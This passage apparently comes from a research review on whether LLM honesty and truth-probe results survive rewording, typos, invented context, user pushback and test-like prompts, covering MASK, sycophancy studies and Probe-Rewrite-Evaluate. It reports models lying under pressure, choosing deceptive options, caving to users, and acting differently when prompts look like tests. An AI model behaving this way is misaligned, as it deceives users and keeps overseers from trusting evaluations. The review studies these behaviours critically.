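| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | over 99.9% | 72.5% |

Lies are therefore concentrated in certain examples, as lost refusals were in Heverin's tests. This is partly due to the scoring, which never counts a lie on an example where the model has no consistent belief. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on about 15 more examples in every 100 when it had ten chances.

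Among 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The negative correlation arises partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. It weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded examples where the model had no consistent belief, and it disappeared when they used ten runs per prompt.

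These scores are from early 2025, and newer models do better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high MASK honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. MASK's individual labels are also in some doubt, beyond ordinary judge error. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between these labels and the verdicts of a model that read the whole transcript, which often flagged lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this matters less for comparing models than for identifying particular lies.

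MASK's pressure prompts deliberately change the context by giving the model a different role, a different goal and a reason to mislead someone, so the results are weak evidence of how typos or synonyms would affect honesty. The ten runs add randomness only to the sampling of the reply.

### Truth probes on misspelled and translated statements

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model's activations still separated true statements from false ones after small changes to their wording. It tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The statements came from a set of simple true and false sentences and from three question sets, with each question joined to one of its possible answers.

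The changes were typing errors and stray punctuation in increasing amounts, word order inverted in the style of the film character Yoda, translation into French and Spanish, and negation, which reverses the truth of a statement. Haller and colleagues both trained and tested their probes on the altered statements. A probe trained only on clean text might fail on altered text even if the model still separated true from false in some other way.

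They used a linear probe, a small neural network, and a method called P(True) that needs no trained classifier. For P(True), they gave the model six worked examples and a question about whether a statement is true, then compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple sentences, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC then fell as the altered statements became less probable to the model, as measured by perplexity. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a line relating AUC to average perplexity. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural-network probe and −0.64 for P(True). Across models, the neural-network probe's slope ranged from −0.07 for the 4B Gemma 3 to −1.53 for the 70B Llama.

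These slopes are hard to interpret as effect sizes, though the direction of the effect is much clearer. The paper calls them standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, so it can't go below −1. The paper also reports −1.76 in one comparison and −0.53 in another for the same model, probe and question set (MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge).

Typos, punctuation changes and inverted word order lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to how improbable they made the text. Translation lowered it more, although the translated statements were no less probable than the originals. Negation had almost no effect on the neural-network probe. Results were more robust for some subjects, such as sociology, than for others, such as history. Subjects that seemed more familiar to the model were not necessarily more robust.

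### Shallow knowledge or weak probes?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form, tied to phrasings seen in training. Their best evidence is that the probes failed even after retraining on altered text, and that P(True) also declined, which a failure of the trained classifiers alone could not explain.

But a garbled sentence can also be hard to read. Someone who cannot read a smudged question about Surat has not forgotten which country the city is in. Translated sentences are legible, but machine translation makes mistakes, and a model trained mostly on English may have learned a fact and still process French poorly.

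A probe's accuracy may also depend on which token it reads. Haller and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each statement, and a typo or stray punctuation mark can change that token. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested an existing truth probe on answers from models playing characters who state falsehoods. The probe scored 0.628 when it read the last token of the statement and 0.900 when it read the token that ends the model's turn.

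The results for model size also suggest that the lack of robustness comes from the probes. The neural-network probe was much less robust on the largest Llama model than on the smaller ones, but P(True) was slightly more robust. If the larger model's knowledge were shallower, both should have become less robust. A probe on a larger model takes more activations as input, so it can more easily overfit the same number of training statements.

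In other studies, the results depended heavily on whether the probe was retrained. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction in the activations that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. Without retraining, the same direction scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 questions in all five model types. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.587 when only individual words changed, 0.593 when the sentence structure changed, and 0.579 after translation into another language and back. Since changing a few words lowered the score about as much as rewording the whole question, the direction had probably captured something specific to its training questions.

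By contrast, *Did you lie?* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of three versions of a follow-up question. One version asked the model whether it had lied, one whether it had been honest and one whether its answer was truthful. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers.)

A probe can also tolerate some rewording without retraining. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the AUC of a signal that separated correct from incorrect answers fell 7.2%, from 0.998 to about 0.93, when answers began with phrases such as "To be precise". This is a mild test, because the rest of the answer did not change.

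Both readings are probably partly right, but the evidence against the probes is stronger. Probes trained on one wording often fail on another, so their failure is weak evidence about the model's knowledge. The decline after retraining is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that these methods find less of the truth signal in unusual text. Asking the model the altered questions directly would be a better test. If it still answered correctly while the probe failed, the knowledge would have survived. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline when they repeated their analysis on questions the model had answered correctly, but it had answered them in their normal form.

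### Beliefs after a hundred invented facts

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stop accepting true statements after reading others that are neither true nor false. The study used 21 open models and statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. Some of the added statements were about fictional places and things, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Others used made-up names, such as Norminsk, that no model is likely to have seen.

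Each model judged a set of true statements as true, false or neither, then judged them again after reading 100 of the added statements. A statement counts as retracted if the model accepted it the first time but not the second. The table gives the median share of accepted statements that models retracted.

| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
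| Made-up names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Statements about fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Statements that are true within a fiction | 17% | 29% |

Some of these retractions may be reasonable. After a hundred sentences about cities that do not exist, a model might take the whole text as fiction and answer "neither" about a real city, which Dies and colleagues count as a retraction. The retractions were also concentrated in ambiguous or obscure statements. Ten of the models retracted statements with an ambiguous name, such as one about Lima in Ohio, and 15 retracted statements about rare concepts.

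With probes, retractions stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. In this experiment, Dies and colleagues relabelled the added statements as true in the probe's training data and retrained the probe. The models did not read those statements as context, as they had in the experiment that measured their answers, and the activations for the test statements stayed the same. The low rates therefore show that the boundary between true and false moves little when the labels change, but not whether models keep their beliefs internally while their answers change. Testing that would require recording activations after the model had read the misleading context.

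### Do honest choices survive rewording?

The closest study to a direct test is by Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*. They gave models dilemmas with an honest option and a deceptive one. In one of them, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The size of the raise varies from $1,000 to $100,000. The stability tests used open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and changed the conditions in three ways:

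- Paraphrasing changed the word choice, the punctuation and sometimes the order of the two options.
- Resampling drew five separate pieces of reasoning at temperature 1, each followed by a decision.
- Activation noise added small random numbers to one layer while the model wrote its reply.

Honest choices rarely changed under paraphrasing or resampling, but a substantial share of deceptive ones did. Noise also reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deception is "metastable", meaning a small disturbance can push the model back to honesty. They suggest this is partly why models chose the honest option more often when they reasoned before answering.

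A difference in flip rates does not establish this, though, because the models already favoured honesty in about 80% of cases without reasoning. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice, choosing honesty in 800 of them each time. Equal numbers of answers must then change in each direction. If 60 change each way, 30% of the 200 deceptive answers flip, but only 7.5% of the 800 honest ones.

Any two random samples from the same model behave like this on average, because they are interchangeable. The rarer answer always has the higher flip rate, here by a factor of four, whatever the geometry of the model's activations. The same is true of paraphrases if the original wording is just one version among many, but not of activation noise, where a normal run is compared with a disturbed one.

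Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues avoids the problem by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases. They took the activations at the end of two pieces of reasoning that led to the same choice, moved gradually from one set to the other, and checked whether the model kept making that choice. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did so throughout for all 192 honest pairs but for only 161 of the 192 deceptive ones. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen did so for every pair of both kinds. With strong noise, it kept its choice for 172 honest and 164 deceptive pairs, a difference well within chance. So deceptive choices seem more fragile in Gemma, but the evidence for a general rule is weak.

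The study also measures advice rather than assertion. A model that recommends keeping quiet about a teammate's work may be sincerely reporting its preference. Under MASK's definition, a model lies only if it asserts something that contradicts its own belief. Still, the results suggest that a model's preference for honest conduct usually persists when the prompt is paraphrased.

Most other work on rewording measures correctness. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a program to write paraphrases that turn a model's correct factual answers into wrong ones. The damaging paraphrases tend to be slightly longer and more complex, but length alone does not identify them. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) studies how stable the internal representations behind correct answers are in 16 models, using 76,766 variations of 4,411 factual and mathematical items.

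No published study appears to have measured honesty itself under small random changes of input. Such a study could take MASK prompts that a model answers honestly, add random typos, and count the replies that contradict the model's belief. It would have to add the same typos to the belief questions. Suppose 6 of 100 misspelled prompts produce an answer that contradicts the original belief, but in 4 of these cases the model also gives the new answer to the misspelled belief questions. Those 4 are changes of belief, so the failure rate for honesty is 2%. As with refusals, the study would also need a control with unedited prompts.

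### When the user expresses doubt

Researchers have studied one small change to a conversation, a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", in much more detail. The follow-up adds no information about the question. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which models changed their answers 46% of the time on average when challenged, and their accuracy fell by about 17%.

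Later results vary widely between models. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), asking one model "Are you sure?" raised its number of correct answers from 169 to 174, because it corrected seven mistakes and abandoned only two right answers. The same question reduced another model's correct answers from 133 to 67.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures two kinds of changed answer separately. In the first, the model abandons a right answer when the user objects without evidence. In the second, it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. A model trained never to change its answers would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

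*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared the effects of different kinds of objection on a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. After an objection, the two models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers with wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. Indiscriminate switching could produce this gap without any bias towards error, because a model that abandons a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. With four options, a model that switched to a random other option 42% of the time would correct 14% of its wrong answers.

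The most effective objection also differed between the two models. On questions where only one of two objections changed Qwen's answer, it was simple doubt 2.7 times as often as an appeal to authority. In the same kind of comparison for Llama, it was an emotional appeal four times as often as simple doubt.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations on eleven frontier models with and without a single line of pushback, about 760,000 times in all, to account for answers that would have changed anyway. The models' rankings when the line asserted the opposite answer were almost unrelated to their rankings when it only expressed doubt, so a single score for "resistance to pressure" would be misleading. Pushback had an effect several times larger when a model was close to undecided, much as borderline requests lose their refusals most easily. But questions on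 which models were certain still made up about half of the most affected cases.

None of these changes proves dishonesty, because a model may treat the user's doubt as evidence and revise its belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to isolate lies told to please the user. It first asks a model science and mathematics questions neutrally to establish its belief. It then repeats them with a short biography of an expert user who states a preferred answer, and labels a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Each case has a control with the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, where the model keeps its original choice. The control rules out simple ignorance, but a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics might still be updating sincerely. Asking the neutral question again without the biography would not show whether the update was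 sincere, because the model would no longer have the expert's opinion to consider.

### When the prompt looks like a test

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look more like ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven versions of each, and a probe trained to tell tests from real use picked the most realistic one. Six models then answered the original and rewritten prompts at temperature zero. The changes, in percentage points, were:

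| Model | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

Xiong and colleagues attribute the changes to models recognising that they are being tested. But rewriting the prompts raised the share that the probe classified as realistic only from 14.8% to 26.4%, which is a small shift for such large changes in behaviour.

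Their example suggests another cause. The original prompt tells the model to play an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, and asks for that character's reply. In the rewritten version, a user competing for a promotion asks how to damage the colleague's reputation. This changes the task from playing a liar to advising one, which is a good reason to answer differently whether or not the model suspects a test.
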